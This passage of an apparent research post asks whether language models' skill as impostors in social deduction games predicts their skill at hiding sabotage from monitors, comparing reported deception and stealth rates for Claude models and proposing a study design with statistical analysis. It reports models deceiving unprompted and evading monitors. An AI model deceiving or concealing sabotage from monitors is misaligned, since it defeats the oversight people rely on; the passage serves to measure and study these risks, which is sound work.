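| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Won 13% of its games as impostor against copies of itself, joint lowest of Mirakhor's 21 models | Stealth rate below 1% on SHADE-Arena |
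| Claude Opus 5 | Deceived in 100% of runs of Four Bridges | Stealth rate of 4–5% on SHADE-Arena and below 1% on LinuxArena |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Deceived in 59% of runs of Four Bridges | Stealth rate near zero on LinuxArena |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well in both settings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly in both, as one would expect if the skills overlap. But the two models played different games and took different sabotage tests. Sonnet 4.6's poor record as an impostor could also be explained by its opponents, which were copies of itself and among the best crewmates in the study.

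Casey and colleagues measured how often Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 deceived in the game without being told to. This reflects willingness rather than skill, because a model can deceive in every run without being good at it. No two models in the table have comparable scores for both skill as an impostor and sabotage, so a correlation can't be calculated.

In the AI Village's Easter egg hunt, Claude Opus 4.6 got an egg past the other agents and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't, which matches the order of their stealth rates on SHADE-Arena in April. But with only two models, the order would match half the time by chance.

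The two literatures mostly study different models, which makes their results harder to compare. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report stealth rates for Claude models, but *Lies We Can See* compares 12 models, none of which is a Claude model.

### General ability could explain a correlation

Even if researchers collected both scores for many models and found that the best impostors were also the best saboteurs, the reason could be that capable models do most things better. In the Minecraft game, models that won more often as impostors also won more often as crewmates (a correlation of +0.71), although the two roles have opposite aims.

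A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related after allowing for a third. If *G* is the game score, *S* the sabotage score and *A* a measure of general ability, the formula is

*r*(*GS*, allowing for *A*) = (*r*GS − *r*GA × *r*SA) / √((1 − *r*GA²)(1 − *r*SA²))

In an invented example, game and sabotage scores correlate at 0.6 with each other, and at 0.8 and 0.7 with general ability. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.43, so the partial correlation is only about 0.09.

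In this example, general ability accounts for 49% of the variation in sabotage scores (0.7²), and adding the game scores raises this to about 49.4%. A developer who already had a good measure of general ability would learn almost nothing about sabotage by running the game. Game scores would still be useful to someone with no other information, because the original correlation of 0.6 allows some prediction whatever its cause.

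Controlling for general ability can also mislead if the measure of ability is imperfect, because some of ability's influence remains. Suppose the raw correlation was 0.56 and ability explained all of it, so that the true partial correlation was zero. If the researchers' index of ability had a correlation of 0.9 with true ability, they would calculate a partial correlation of about 0.20, which they might mistake for a shared skill at deception.

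Controlling for general ability can also remove too much. Planning ahead and working out what other people know are arguably part of general ability, and they are also the skills that the game and sabotage are supposed to share. A partial correlation near zero therefore wouldn't show that the two share nothing, because a general capability test might already measure the skills they share.

A single index of general ability may not be enough. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of how often agents deceive, found that stronger models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks designed to induce deception, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding tasks. Claude models also deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability. These results suggest that the relationship between general ability and deception depends on the task and the developer, though skill at deception might follow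 a different pattern from its frequency.

### A dozen models are too few

Studies of these games compare models by the dozen, and correlations from samples of that size are very imprecise. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. The usual method converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

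For *r* = 0.5, *z* is about 0.549. Its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3), which is 1/3 for 12 models. The 95% confidence interval for *z* is 0.549 ± 1.96/3, or −0.104 to 1.203, which converts back to a correlation between −0.10 and 0.83. The result would be consistent with no relationship and also with a very strong one.

Controlling for general ability widens the interval further. With 12 models, the partial correlation of 0.09 in the invented example would have an interval from about −0.54 to 0.66.

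To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 models. For a true correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85. Playing more games with the same 12 models would make each model's score more precise, but the sample size would still be 12.

Closely related models also provide less evidence than unrelated ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates across tasks in *DecepEval* despite their different capability scores, possibly because they share much of their training. Twenty-nine models from four developers might therefore provide much less evidence than 29 unrelated models would.

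### A study that could decide the matter

A better study would give both tests to the same model versions, within a few weeks of each other and with the same reasoning settings. It would instruct the models to deceive in both tests, so that neither score depended on how willing a model was to deceive unprompted. Researchers would also have to record refusals separately, since a model that refuses may still have the skill.

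To measure skill at the game, the study would need separate scores for persuasion in meetings and for avoiding suspicion beforehand, not just a win rate. Researchers could get these scores by replaying meetings from saved games. The results from He et al. are a good reason to include several opponents.

Technical ability needs a separate test. Each model could write an honest version of the sales pipeline for one user. Another user could openly ask the same model for a version that leaves out some valid records. Neither task requires hiding anything, so failure would point to weak engineering.

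The study should then count only the runs in which the agent completed the side task, and score concealment as the share of those runs that the monitor didn't flag. This separates skill at hiding from skill at engineering, but it introduces selection bias, because models may be scored on different tasks. Suppose one model completes only the five easiest side tasks and goes unflagged in 60% of those runs, while another completes all 20 and goes unflagged in 40%. The second may still be better at hiding if the harder tasks are also harder to conceal. A fair comparison would use only tasks that both models can complete, or adjust for the difficulty of each task.

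Each model also needs enough completed runs. If the monitor misses 6 of 30 runs, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%. Honest runs by every model would show whether some models look suspicious even when they do nothing wrong. Since changing the monitor can reverse a ranking, the study should use more than one monitor.

Even a careful study of this kind would have too few models to compare. Researchers could get around this by training one copy of a capable open model to play the impostor and another to play the crewmate, then giving both the same sabotage test. The copies would start with the same technical ability, so a difference in concealment would be better evidence that game skill matters than a correlation across different models. Anthropic did something similar when it trained Claude Mythos 5 on one sabotage test and found a partial improvement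 on another. But the experiment might produce a more dangerous model. *Lies We Can See* trained only a crewmate and says it did not optimize any model to deceive more effectively.

If the game and sabotage draw on a shared skill at deception, game scores and concealment should have a partial correlation of perhaps 0.5 or more after controlling for technical and general ability. The correlation should hold across opponents and monitors, and the copy trained as an impostor should hide its sabotage better than the copy trained as a crewmate. If general ability is the cause, the raw correlation should be high but mostly disappear after controlling for ability, and the two copies should hide sabotage about equally well.

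If the skills were separate, even the raw correlation would be close to zero. To show that they are separate, the interval around the correlation would have to be narrow enough to rule out a useful relationship. Testing 12 models would produce a wide interval around zero, which is compatible with all of these explanations.

A mixed result seems quite likely. Skill at avoiding suspicion might predict skill at concealing sabotage, but skill at talking crewmates out of a suspicion might not, since a saboteur whose work looks normal may never have to explain itself. In that case, performance in a game with a long task phase and few meetings would predict skill at sabotage better than performance in a game built around debate.
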